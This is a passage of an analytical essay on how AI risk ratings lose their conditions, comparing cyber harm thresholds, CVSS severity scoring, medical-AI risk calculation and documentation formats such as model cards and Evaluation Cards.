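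The dollar figure is very uncertain. It depends on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Scaling the result in proportion gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs themselves, and about 73% of the added harm comes from everyday crime such as phishing, where they assume that AI doesn't help defenders. They also took the $1 billion reference point from laws about single incidents, although their own figure is an annual total. The estimate is good enough to suggest that harm from unrestricted access would be far above the reference point, but not to decide whether particular restrictions are sufficient.

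Their proposed trigger for stronger cyber safeguards is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and it doesn't depend on the dollar figure. A model crosses the threshold if its rate of completing the whole attack is distinguishable from zero. In tests, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six of ten, so both would have crossed the threshold if their developers had shared it. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High, but Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview had no equivalent label despite completing the attack more often.

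Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But with their method, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so one lucky run is still enough. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten runs and a 92% chance in 50. The number of runs therefore affects how strict the threshold is, and they are right to insist on fixing it in advance.

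They could not set a similar trigger for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that analysts have almost nothing to check their estimates against, whereas cybercrime is common enough for them to use real losses. No existing test of biological risk covers the whole process, has support across companies, and is still hard enough for current models.

A biological attack also requires several steps, and help with one of them may not matter much. Suppose an attack has three steps with chances of success of 50%, 10% and 10%, so the overall chance is 0.5%. A model that makes the first step certain only doubles this to 1%. If the first step is finding information and the others are laboratory work, a model could get a perfect score on a knowledge test but increase the risk only slightly. Anterola and colleagues would therefore base a future threshold on help with the physical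 steps, but they warn that laboratory automation may make those steps easier.

The table compares what each scheme uses with the six qualifying conditions. "Not shown" means a reader can't learn the condition from the label alone.

| Scheme | Evaluated object | Modality | Threshold | Comparator | Mitigation state | Verification scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk | A system and its intended purpose | Not shown | Listed products and uses, with exceptions | None | Not shown | Company classifies itself; authorities can check |
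| EU systemic risk | A general-purpose model | Not shown | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP, or by designation | The most advanced models of the time | Not shown | Developer notifies the Commission and can contest |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | A model in one risk area | Not shown | Yellow and red lines | Not shown | Not shown, though some tests count refusals | The lab's own tests |
| CORTEX | A vulnerability in an AI system | Not shown | Five bands | Not shown | Included in the score but not visible | Not shown |
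| Credo AI's Risk Profiles | A named AI system | Depends on the profile | No single grade | Depends on the profile | Described in the profile | Compiled from public information |
| Biological AI tiers | A use of AI, in context | Not shown | Expert judgement | None | Possible controls listed beside the tier | Not validated |
| Expected harm | A model and how people get access to it | Not shown | Proposed for cyberattacks, not yet possible for biology | Harm without AI | Included in the exposure factor | Would need outside audits |

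## Severity scores in software security and risk categories in medicine

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Each score comes with a line of text that lists every input to the calculation, whereas most AI risk labels omit several of the conditions behind them. FIRST, an American nonprofit that supports computer security teams, owns CVSS and lets anyone use it for free. In return, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) requires people who publish CVSS data to include the line of text with the score.

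### What goes into a score

FIRST calls the inputs metrics and sorts them into four groups.

| Group | What it covers | Who usually fills it in | Changes the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | How hard the flaw is to attack, and how much damage a successful attack does | The software's vendor or a public database | Yes |
| Threat | Whether attackers have working code or have already used it | The organisation that runs the software | Yes |
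| Environmental | Local protections, and how important the affected system is | The organisation that runs the software | Yes |
| Supplemental | Extra context, such as whether an attack could injure someone | The vendor | No |

Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

Vendors don't know how each customer has set up the software, so they normally publish only a base score. CVSS then fills the gaps with worst-case values. If nobody enters threat information, CVSS scores the flaw as if attackers were already exploiting it. This is sensible because missing information then can't make a flaw look milder. AI ratings often do the opposite, so gaps in testing can make a model look safer. OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, although most of the tests behind those ratings did not involve voice.

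In version 4.0, FIRST added labels that show which groups of metrics an assessor used. CVSS-B means base metrics only, CVSS-BT means base and threat metrics, CVSS-BE means base and environmental metrics, and CVSS-BTE means all three. A score of 7.7 labelled CVSS-B describes a flaw in a reasonable worst case, whereas the same score labelled CVSS-BTE takes into account one organisation's network and what that organisation knows about current attacks. FIRST wants the label shown wherever the score appears.

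### Reading a vector string

FIRST calls the line of text a vector string. Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging software Log4j, scored 10.0 under CVSS 3.1. *v3.1 vs v4.0*, a comparison on a personal website, gives its full vector string, which begins `CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L`. The version number comes first, followed by eight codes separated by slashes. The table explains the codes in order.

| Code | Metric and value | Meaning |
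|---|---|---|
| AV:N | Attack vector: network | An attacker can strike from anywhere on the internet |
| AC:L | Attack complexity: low | There is no special obstacle to get past |
| PR:N | Privileges required: none | The attacker doesn't need an account |
| UI:N | User interaction: none | Nobody has to click on anything |
| S:C | Scope: changed | The damage can spread beyond the flawed software |
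| C:H, I:H, A:H | Confidentiality, integrity and availability: high | The attacker can read data, change it and shut the system down |

PrintNightmare, a flaw in the Windows printing service, scored 8.8. Its string differs in two places because the attacker needs a basic account (PR:L) and the damage stays within the flawed system (S:U). Someone who saw only the scores, 10.0 and 8.8, could not tell that a company could reduce its exposure to PrintNightmare by controlling who has an account.

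A CVSS score alone loses a lot of information. Version 4.0 has 11 base metrics with two to four values each, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3⁶ = 104,976 possible combinations. There are only 101 possible scores, from 0.0 to 10.0 in steps of 0.1, so more than 1,000 combinations share each score on average.

### One flaw, many scores

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* shows how local conditions change a score, using the example of a flaw that lets an attacker take complete control of a network device over the internet. The flaw's version 4.0 string matches the website's translation of Log4Shell except that the damage doesn't spread to other systems, so its base score is 9.3 instead of 10.0. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

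| Local condition | Added to the string | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None considered | | 9.3 (Critical) |
| A firewall blocks attacks from outside the local network | MAV:A | 8.7 (High) |
| A security system recognises and blocks the known attack | MAC:H | 7.7 (High) |
| The device runs only some of the time | MAT:P | 7.7 (High) |
| Only administrators have the necessary access | MPR:H | 7.3 (High) |
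| Demonstration code is public, but nobody has reported an attack | E:P | 6.4 (Medium) |

The fourth row adds a protection, but the score stays the same because CVSS groups attack complexity with attack requirements and gives the pair only two levels. A flaw that already needs a complex attack doesn't score lower for also needing good timing. The vector string still records the extra protection.

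With further protections and no public attack code, FIRST lowers the same flaw's score to 0.1. The mitigations in place can therefore move a flaw's score across almost the whole scale. The difference between Astra's default safeguards and Daybreak Blue showed that mitigations can matter about as much for AI models.

FIRST does not list which protections justify which changes. It recommends that organisations check that a protection works before they count it, but each organisation decides for itself. A company that wants fewer urgent repairs has a reason to overrate its protections. An auditor could at least see from the string which metrics the company had changed.

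The string would not show the auditor whether the firewall worked. It contains no date, although threats change over time, and it doesn't identify the assessor or the evidence for each value. Version 3.1 had an optional metric for confidence in the report of a flaw, but FIRST dropped it from version 4.0, noting that its value was usually the same. Of the six conditions that matter for AI ratings, CVSS probably handles verification scope worst.

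### Severity and risk

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that base scores measure severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk". The same flaw can matter a great deal in one system and very little in another. FIRST gives the example of screens that show a cafeteria's menu. The menu is public, a false one does little harm, and people can ask the staff what is being served if the screens fail. A Critical flaw in those screens may deserve less attention than a Medium flaw in the payroll system.

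FIRST considers a full CVSS-BTE score "much closer to 'Risk'", but even that score includes no estimate of how often attacks will happen. The only metric in the threat group records whether somebody has attacked the flaw, published demonstration code, or done neither. CVSS also leaves out the money a company would lose and the number of customers affected. A "Critical" rating for a flaw therefore doesn't include a probability of harm, and neither does a "Critical" rating for an AI model.

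The warning is older than version 4.0, since FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* already had a section headed "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk". Yet Kaspersky's *All about CVSS* says that people still misuse the scoring rules after two decades, and experts cited in Synack's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed* say that most organisations focus on the base score. These are opinions rather than survey results, and both security companies may profit from selling something better. But their claim is plausible, because organisations can get base scores for free from the American government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which assesses base metrics for every published flaw but not threat or environmental metrics.

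Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* reports that the payment card industry and parts of the American government require the use of CVSS.

The base score is a poor way to decide what to fix first. According to Synack, more than half of the roughly 25,000 flaws disclosed in 2022 were High or Critical by base score. Sophos cites research in which the median organisation could fix 15% of its open flaws in a month. At that rate, an organisation with half its flaws rated High or Critical could fix only 30% of those in a month, even if it fixed nothing else, and the label wouldn't help it choose which ones.

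Threat information would help a great deal. FIRST estimates that only 3% to 5% of catalogued flaws have known exploits. Even if all of those were High or Critical, at least nine in ten High or Critical flaws would have no known exploit. Attackers may still develop exploits for these flaws later, so an organisation can't ignore them, but it can give them lower priority.

The labels in version 4.0 reveal this problem but do not solve it. An organisation that sees "CVSS-B" knows that the score does not account for its own network, but it still has to make that assessment itself. FIRST admits that gathering the environmental data takes considerable time and money. A buyer of an AI model would face the same problem with a rating that omitted the deployment conditions.

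### How precise is the scale?

FIRST built the version 4.0 scale from expert opinion, although a score to one decimal place looks like a measurement. FIRST's volunteers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of base, threat and environmental metrics into 270 sets. Experts then compared examples from the sets and judged which were more severe. FIRST turned their answers into a ranking with Elo, the method used to rank chess players, treating each comparison as a match.

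Experts would usually, but not always, consider a higher-ranked set more severe. Under the standard chess formula, a player rated 100 points higher wins about 64% of the time. If FIRST's version works the same way, experts would disagree with the ranking of two sets 100 points apart in about 36% of comparisons.

The boundaries between Low, Medium, High and Critical depend on even fewer people. FIRST asked its working group of more than 30 members to mark the boundaries in the ranking. Five members did, and FIRST averaged their answers. The difference between 8.9 and 9.0 therefore means very little, although an organisation with a rule for Critical flaws might repair a 9.0 tonight and an 8.9 next month.

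Assessors can also make mistakes when they fill in the metrics. In the network device example, FIRST's implementation guide describes the last step as a change to "Unproven", with no reported exploits, but the string contains E:P, which means that demonstration code is public. The guide also describes the required privileges as rising from Low to High, while the string starts at None. These are small slips in a teaching example, but they show that even the maintainers of CVSS can describe an input wrongly. A reader who had only the 6.4 score, without the string, could not have noticed either mistake.

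Two assessors can also correctly give the same flaw different scores. FIRST allows several base scores when a flaw affects different versions of a product or different operating systems. A score should therefore be reported with the product's name, much as an AI rating should be reported with the model version.

### Extending CVSS to AI

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has a project to develop an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. FIRST already lets industries add their own metrics to CVSS as long as they keep the official ones, and it mentions privacy and cars as possible areas.

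CVSS suits AI products best when the flaw is an ordinary software flaw. For example, if strangers can read private documents on a server that an AI agent uses, an assessor can score the flaw as usual.

Attacks on the model itself are harder to score because they often work only some of the time. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 operated a computer in Anthropic's tests, hidden instructions usually failed on a single attempt but achieved many more of the attackers' goals over 200 attempts. CVSS's attack complexity metric doesn't account for the number of attempts. Its attack requirements metric has a value for attacks that succeed only occasionally, but it doesn't distinguish a 1% success rate from a 60% one, so two such attacks could have identical CVSS vector strings.

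Many of the dangers that AI risk ratings cover don't involve this kind of flaw. If a chatbot helps somebody plan a biological attack, no private data leaks, nobody alters any files, and the chatbot keeps running. An assessor who followed the base metrics would enter None for every kind of damage, and the score would be 0.

An AI extension could add a metric for harm to people outside the system, but its designers would have to decide how much that harm should count. If they followed FIRST's method and added a separate metric with three levels, the 270 sets could become 810, with about nine times as many pairs to compare. They could avoid that work by choosing a formula themselves, but the result would then depend on the weights they chose, as it does in Artificial Analysis's Safety Index.

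CVSS also scores one flaw at a time. An extension could produce a good score for each weakness in an AI model without specifying how to combine those scores into an overall rating.

### The likeliest diagnosis is not the risk

A vector string records the inputs to a score but not how certain the assessor was about them. An assessor who is 70% sure that an attacker needs no account writes PR:N, just as one who is certain would. Humpherys and Jones (2026) examine the same problem in medical AI in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*. They use the term "hardening" for a system's replacement of several probabilities with the single most likely label.

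Suppose an AI tool assesses a patient with chest discomfort and decides that acid reflux is the most likely cause. A doctor needs to know how likely the patient is to die or have a cardiac arrest in the next 30 days. To calculate this, multiply the probability of each possible cause by the risk for patients who have that cause, then add up the results:

R = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ

Here q₁ is the probability that the patient has the first cause, r₁ is the risk among patients who have it, and n is the number of possible causes. Humpherys and Jones use invented figures.

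| Cause | Probability (q) | Risk given the cause (r) | Deaths or cardiac arrests per 1,000 such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux or a similar problem | 52% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Acute coronary syndrome (blocked blood flow to the heart) | 18% | 15% | 27 |
| Clot in the lungs | 8% | 10% | 8 |
| Tear in the aorta | 4% | 50% | 20 |
| Total | 100% | | 55.7 |

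The patient's risk is about 5.6%. Someone who received only the label "reflux" and looked up the risk for reflux would get 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of more than 50. The tool chose the most likely cause correctly, so this case would count as a success in a test of its accuracy.

Hardening causes two errors. It discards the probabilities of the other causes, and it assigns the patient the risk of people who definitely have reflux. A hospital could fix the second error by measuring outcomes for all patients whom the tool labels as having reflux, including those with a cause that the tool missed. The average risk for the group would then be right, but a patient whose second most likely cause is muscle pain would still get the same risk estimate as one whose second most likely cause is a torn aorta.

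### The breast-imaging example

Radiologists use a system called BI-RADS to categorize findings in breast images. Each category has a range of cancer risk and a recommended next step. Category 3 is "probably benign", with a risk of no more than about 2%. Category 4A is "low suspicion", with a risk above 2% and up to 10%.

In Humpherys and Jones's example, an AI tool gives a 70% chance that an expert radiologist would choose category 3 and a 30% chance of category 4A. They assume a cancer risk of 1% in category 3 and 6% in category 4A:

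R = (0.70 × 0.01) + (0.30 × 0.06) = 0.007 + 0.018 = 0.025

Among 1,000 such examinations, about 700 would belong in category 3 and include 7 cancers. The other 300 would belong in category 4A and include 18. The most likely label is therefore "probably benign", but the overall risk of cancer is 2.5%, which is above that category's 2% ceiling. With these figures, the risk stays above 2% until the tool's probability for category 3 reaches 80%.

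Humpherys and Jones do not conclude that the radiologist should change the category to 4A. A BI-RADS category describes what an expert sees in an image. The 2% ceiling applies to findings that really belong in category 3, while the calculated 2.5% applies to a finding that only probably belongs there.

The overall risk also depends on the risk assumed for each category. If the true risk in each category could differ from the assumed one by half a percentage point, the overall risk could be anywhere from 2% to 3%. How common category 4A is at the clinic also affects the result. If the developers trained the tool where 10% of findings belonged in category 4A and a clinic used it where 40% did, then after a standard correction the same image would have a 72% chance of belonging in category 4A and a cancer risk of 4.6%.

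The formula gives the right risk only if the tool's probabilities are correct and patients in the same category face the same risk, whatever else the tool knows about them. If age changes the risk within category 3, for example, the formula can do worse than a well-chosen label. Humpherys and Jones have no patient data, so they show that hardening can hide a serious risk, but not how often it does.

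### From patients to AI models

The same arithmetic applies when a developer is unsure how to rate a model. Suppose the developer of Heron thinks there is a 70% chance that the model is Medium and a 30% chance that it is High. If releasing a Medium model would add $1 million of harm a year and releasing a High model would add $100 million, the expected harm is $30.7 million a year. A reader who saw "Medium" and assumed $1 million would underestimate the expected harm by a factor of about 30.

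This calculation supports OpenAI's precautionary High ratings and is an argument against using "more likely than not" as the standard for placing a model in a dangerous category. Humpherys and Jones make the same point about health insurers. An insurer that paid for scans only when a serious cause was more likely than not would refuse to cover one for the chest-pain patient, whose chance of a serious cause is 30%.

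But nobody has data on AI models like the data doctors can collect on breast cancer. Clinics can follow thousands of patients and count the cancers in each category. AI companies release only a few major models a year, and the catastrophes they worry about most have not happened. The companies can't easily check whether their 30% figure is right, and the harm figures are even less certain. A difference of half a percentage point was enough to undermine the BI-RADS result, while the top of Anterola and colleagues' plausible range for the annual cost of cybercrime is ten times the bottom.

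AI risk categories also overlap, whereas the diagnoses in the formula are mutually exclusive. A model can be High for both cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a developer can't assume that the two probabilities add up to 100%. The formula works when a developer is uncertain about the level within one category, as in Heron's case.

The assumption that everything with the same label has the same risk is even less realistic for AI. A High model that only vetted experts can use poses a different risk from one that anyone can download. The label also changes the risk, because developers add safeguards to models they rate High. A well-protected High model could cause less harm than a Medium one released without safeguards. Medicine has a similar problem, because doctors treat the patients they consider seriously ill. Humpherys and Jones's risk figures hold only if the tool doesn't change that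 treatment.

Their method for incomplete lists is easier to apply. Suppose the insurer learns only the probabilities of the two harmless causes of chest pain, which total 70%. If it rescales them to 100%, it ignores the serious causes and calculates a risk of only 0.1%. If it knows that the missing 30% belongs to causes with risks between 10% and 50%, it can calculate that the patient's risk is between 3.1% and 15.1%. Even the lower figure is enough to approve the scan if the insurer pays whenever the risk is at least 2%.

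A developer could report the missing probability in the same way. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. Readers could tell that the probability was above zero, but not whether it was 1% or 40%. If OpenAI had put the probability at 20%, and a Critical model would do 10 to 100 times the harm of a High one, the expected harm would have been 2.8 to 20.8 times that of a model known to be High. Even the lower end of that range would be a reason to add safeguards before the tests were finished.

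## Documentation that keeps a rating's conditions attached

Developers who want readers to know the conditions behind an AI model's risk rating usually write them in a model card or system card. Both can be long, and few people who repeat a rating will read them, so researchers have been looking for shorter formats and for records that software can pass along with a score.

### From model cards to system cards

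Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in a 2018 preprint and published the paper in 2019. A model card is a short document that explains what a model is for, how well it performs and where it is biased or unreliable.

A model card describes little of the product around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without the rest of the car. Meta argued for documenting whole systems instead, and has published 22 system cards for features such as the ranking of posts on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards when they release models. Microsoft has similar "transparency notes", and Google relies more on model cards. The companies have no common format, so a buyer comparing the safeguards on two models may have to search two long documents with different layouts. Sidhpurwala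 and colleagues, who work for the software company Red Hat, want cards that software can read, with a standard identifier for each safety hazard.

The American standards institute, NIST, is drafting a common documentation format for models and datasets only. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) leaves out the classifiers that filter a model's answers, because NIST considers the documentation of whole systems less mature. This would be a serious gap in a record of risk, since a document about the model alone would be the same whether Astra ran with its default safeguards or in a less restricted setting.

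### What Evaluation Cards draw together

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that gathers documentation from existing sources, so developers don't have to fill in another form. It combines records of individual test runs, catalogues of models, and descriptions of benchmarks that an AI model extracts from papers and code repositories. In June 2026, it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

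The website traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH is Artificial Analysis's accuracy figure for the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark. This matters because three organisations report GPT-5 scores on MATH-500 ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%.

Each result comes with information on whether someone else could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with other reports. Two scores for the same model and test trigger a warning if they differ by more than 5% of the scale.

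Reuel and colleagues measure completeness with 28 fields, such as a benchmark's purpose, scoring method and known limitations. A field earns 1 if it is full and 0 if it is empty, and a field with several parts earns the fraction that is full:

completeness = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₈) / 28

A benchmark with 20 full fields, one half-full field and seven empty ones would score 20.5/28, or 73%.

### What was missing

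For 96.5% of the results, the website lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The website checks every result for the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. Tests of AI agents also need an evaluation plan and limits on what the agent may use, and none of those results included either.

In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

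The median benchmark had a completeness score of 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields. Many of those fields come from descriptions on the website, which has matching descriptions for just 211 of its 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description averaged 93% and the rest 11%. The median is therefore low mainly because most benchmarks have no description on the website yet, though their creators may have published plenty of information elsewhere. Some of the developers' missing settings could also be in documents that the software has not collected.

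Independent confirmation was also rare, as 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks had a result from only one party. Reuel and colleagues could compare scores from different organisations on the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the 5% limit. In one case, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on a general knowledge test and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same model.

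The website documents benchmark scores rather than risk ratings, and so far it covers only language models. It would have no obvious place for the voice study behind one of GPT-4o's ratings.

### Why Evaluation Cards give no grade

Reuel and colleagues do not judge whether a score is good enough, because that depends on the use and on local law. A chatbot that refuses 90% of harmful requests might be acceptable inside a company but not in a school. They also don't give letter grades or pass marks for completeness. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* website calls an absent field "a claim not made", which is different from an error.

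They worry that developers will nevertheless present a high completeness score as proof of a good test, even though a useless test could score 100% if it were perfectly documented. Stating the score's limits may not prevent this, since a figure like 93% looks like a grade.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a voluntary draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. According to Executive Gov, NIST wants evaluators to make qualified claims, state their uncertainty and avoid generalising beyond what a test was meant to cover. AI 800-2 would not apply to OpenAI's persuasion studies, because they used human participants, but the advice against overgeneralising is still relevant. Measuring opinions on three political topics supports a claim about persuasion on those topics much better than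 it supports a rating for a whole model.

AI 800-2 is mainly for technical staff. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to acknowledge non-technical readers as well, because insurers and regulators increasingly rely on test results. NAAIMES (2026), international guidance on automated evaluations, does not cover how to interpret results. Developers can therefore follow detailed advice on testing and still have to decide for themselves how to turn a result into a rating such as "Medium".

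### A short card against a long report

Shorter documents can help people use information about risk. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-page card that covers an AI system's benefits, risks, safeguards, data and accuracy. A box in the corner shows the system's risk class under the EU AI Act, and a QR code links to the full report.

The researchers tested the card with two hypothetical supermarket systems. One, which they classed as high-risk, recognises customers' faces at the checkout, and the other, which they classed as limited-risk, reads number plates in the car park. Each of the 235 participants used the card for one system and a longer report with similar content for the other.

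After reading each document, participants wrote an email of 50 to 250 words. Developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee for or against the system. Members of the public, selected to match the American population by age, sex and race, wrote to the company using the system, either to thank it or to ask it to remove the system. Two researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5.

| Group | Participants | Email score, report | Email score, card | Time, report | Time, card | Preferred the card |
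|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 65 | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 65 | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| General public | 105 | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

The improvement in the emails is large, and it is encouraging that experts benefited too. The researchers who scored the emails did not know which document each writer had used. But they had helped design the card, and they gave high scores to emails that covered risks, data, benefits and safeguards, which are also the card's main sections, so a participant could score well by working through the card section by section. Since there was no correct decision about either system, the study can't show that the card led to better decisions.

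The study also can't separate the effects of length and layout, because the card was both shorter and more visual than the report. Some participants found the card too simple, and about four in ten of the experts preferred the report. Bogucka and colleagues conclude that a card should accompany a full report rather than replace it.

### A record for GPT-4o's "Medium"

The record below applies the same idea to OpenAI's rating of GPT-4o. It is an illustration that OpenAI has not issued or approved. EMPTY marks information missing from OpenAI's system card. UNCONFIRMED marks details missing from the card's persuasion section that OpenAI may have published elsewhere.

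| Field | Illustrative entry | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-4o | UNCONFIRMED: the dated version that OpenAI tested |
| Modality | Text set the rating; voice was Low | |
| Threshold | About as persuasive as typical human-written content; marginally crossed | EMPTY: the numerical cut-off |
| Comparator | Articles by professional writers | |
| Mitigation state | Before mitigations | EMPTY: a rating after mitigations |
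| Verification scope | OpenAI's own tests and advisory group; no outside audit of the persuasion studies reported | |
| Aggregation rule | Highest rating, first across text and voice, then across four risk categories | |
| Date | System card of 8 August 2024 | UNCONFIRMED: when the studies took place |

The record's verification field is filled in. It states that there was no outside audit, which is unfavourable but still an answer. The record is incomplete because the cut-off is missing.

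Counting completed fields would not show which gap matters most. If each of the four incomplete fields earned half a point, the record would be 75% complete. Adding either the cut-off or the dates of the studies would raise that to 81%, although readers would learn much less from the dates.

The record also lacks separate fields for the conditions of any attack on the model and the remaining uncertainty, both of which Samadi would want it to include. Leaving out the uncertainty is an important omission because the result is so close to a boundary.

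A one-line version, also only an illustration, could be:

> GPT-4o borderline Medium for written persuasion before safeguards, OpenAI says

At ten words, this would fit in a headline. It still includes the modality, the mitigation state and who made the judgement. "Borderline" comes before "Medium" so that an editor who cuts words from the end will keep the qualifier.

But the line omits the comparison with professional writers, the date, the model version and the cut-off. Readers wouldn't know that voice and the other three categories were Low, or that nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked the result. "Written persuasion" also suggests articles, although OpenAI tested chatbots too. Some readers may take "before safeguards" to mean that OpenAI later fixed the problem.

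### Readers in a hurry

Most people who see a rating will never open its record. The Impact Assessment Card study provides little evidence about them, because its participants were paid to read and had to pass attention checks. The study showed that a card can work better than a report, but it had no group that saw only a risk label, so it didn't test whether a card works better than a label alone.

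Bogucka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which non-experts found long model cards harder to understand than a short one. But the short card slightly reduced their trust in the AI, so a company that cares mainly about trust has a reason to prefer a long one.

The most practical reply is to put the main conditions next to the rating and the rest one click away. The Evaluation Cards website does something similar. Its default view replaces a list of missing settings with the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Reuel and colleagues had interviewed officials and other policy specialists, who asked for clear takeaways because they had little time. Reuel and colleagues have yet to test systematically whether readers understand this view, and the volunteers who explored EuroSafeAI's dashboard are a reminder that readers may see a score's conditions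 without understanding its limits.

### Issuers who choose what to show

A company that fills in its own record can emphasise the conditions that make it look good. A study of model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, found that developers often described how they had trained a model but said little about its evaluation and environmental impact.

Fixed fields show readers what is missing. If OpenAI had written a free-form summary of GPT-4o's rating, few people would have noticed the missing cut-off, but "EMPTY" in a table is hard to overlook. The Evaluation Cards website goes further by gathering records itself, so a developer can't hide a blank field by declining to fill in the form.

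Fixed fields do not prevent vague answers, though. A developer could write "humans" as the comparator, which might mean professional writers or people recruited online for a few dollars. The software behind the benchmark descriptions checks that an entry is accurate, but not that it includes the most important facts, so someone independent still has to read the answers. The body that designs the form also has to be independent, or an issuer could leave out an awkward field. NIST's template would help with this, but its use would be voluntary.

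### Summaries, machine-readable records and expiry dates

A summary can leave out fields even when the record is complete. Journalists often drop conditions, as the coverage of GPT-4o showed, and an AI system that summarises a system card could do the same.

A machine-readable record can help keep a rating's conditions attached. Software could store the conditions as a line of codes, like the vector strings in CVSS, and copy them whenever it copies the rating. In an example from Reuel and colleagues, the original record of a GPT-4o test names the version of 20 November 2024. Their software files the result under "GPT-4o" but keeps the date and the original name, so readers can compare all GPT-4o results and still see which version produced each one.

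The software correctly matched 98.3% of model names, 86.7% of metric names and 77.4% of benchmark names in samples of 200 each. If those errors were independent and equally common in every record, about 66% of records would have all three names right. The true share is probably higher, because the most common names should be the easiest to match. But a wrong match can attach a score to the wrong test, which is worse than leaving the field blank. People can also still copy "Medium" by hand without the codes.

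An expiry date would also keep a rating from outlasting the model it describes. The November version of GPT-4o came out more than three months after OpenAI published the "Medium" rating. If OpenAI had tied the rating to one dated version, the rating would not have covered the November version until OpenAI renewed it.

Issuers have shown little sign so far that they would keep such dates current. The Evaluation Cards website has a voluntary field for whether a model or benchmark is current, outdated or replaced, and it was empty for every benchmark, though the website was new and developers may not have had time to fill it in. Old headlines would also stay online even after a rating expired. Frequent expiry would be expensive if each update needed full tests, and it would tempt developers to renew a rating after a quick comparison with the previous version.

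### Declining to issue an overall rating

An issuer can avoid some of these problems by giving no overall rating. Reuel and colleagues apply this principle to averages as well as grades. When a test suite reports five benchmark scores for GPT-4o and a mean of 0.634, their software labels the mean as a summary and excludes it from leaderboards and wider averages. Readers can still see the mean, and the label makes clear that it isn't a sixth test result.

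The best evidence for this approach is the press coverage of Astra, which continued to mention the category after OpenAI stopped issuing overall ratings. But some of those reports still confused capability with risk, so separate ratings also need their conditions stated.

Refusing to give an overall rating also fails to meet the needs of people who want one. In the focus groups that helped design the Impact Assessment Card, a developer asked for a star rating so that buyers could quickly tell how safe a system was. If the issuer doesn't provide a rating, a journalist or competitor who knows less about the tests may provide one instead, as happened with Gray Swan's tracker.

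An issuer could meet part of that demand by publishing the decision that the rating was meant to support. For example, OpenAI could have announced that GPT-4o was eligible for release and listed the four category ratings beneath, with "borderline" next to persuasion. Readers would have learned whether the model could be released, which is what the highest-category rule was designed to decide, without seeing a one-word rating that seemed to describe the whole model.
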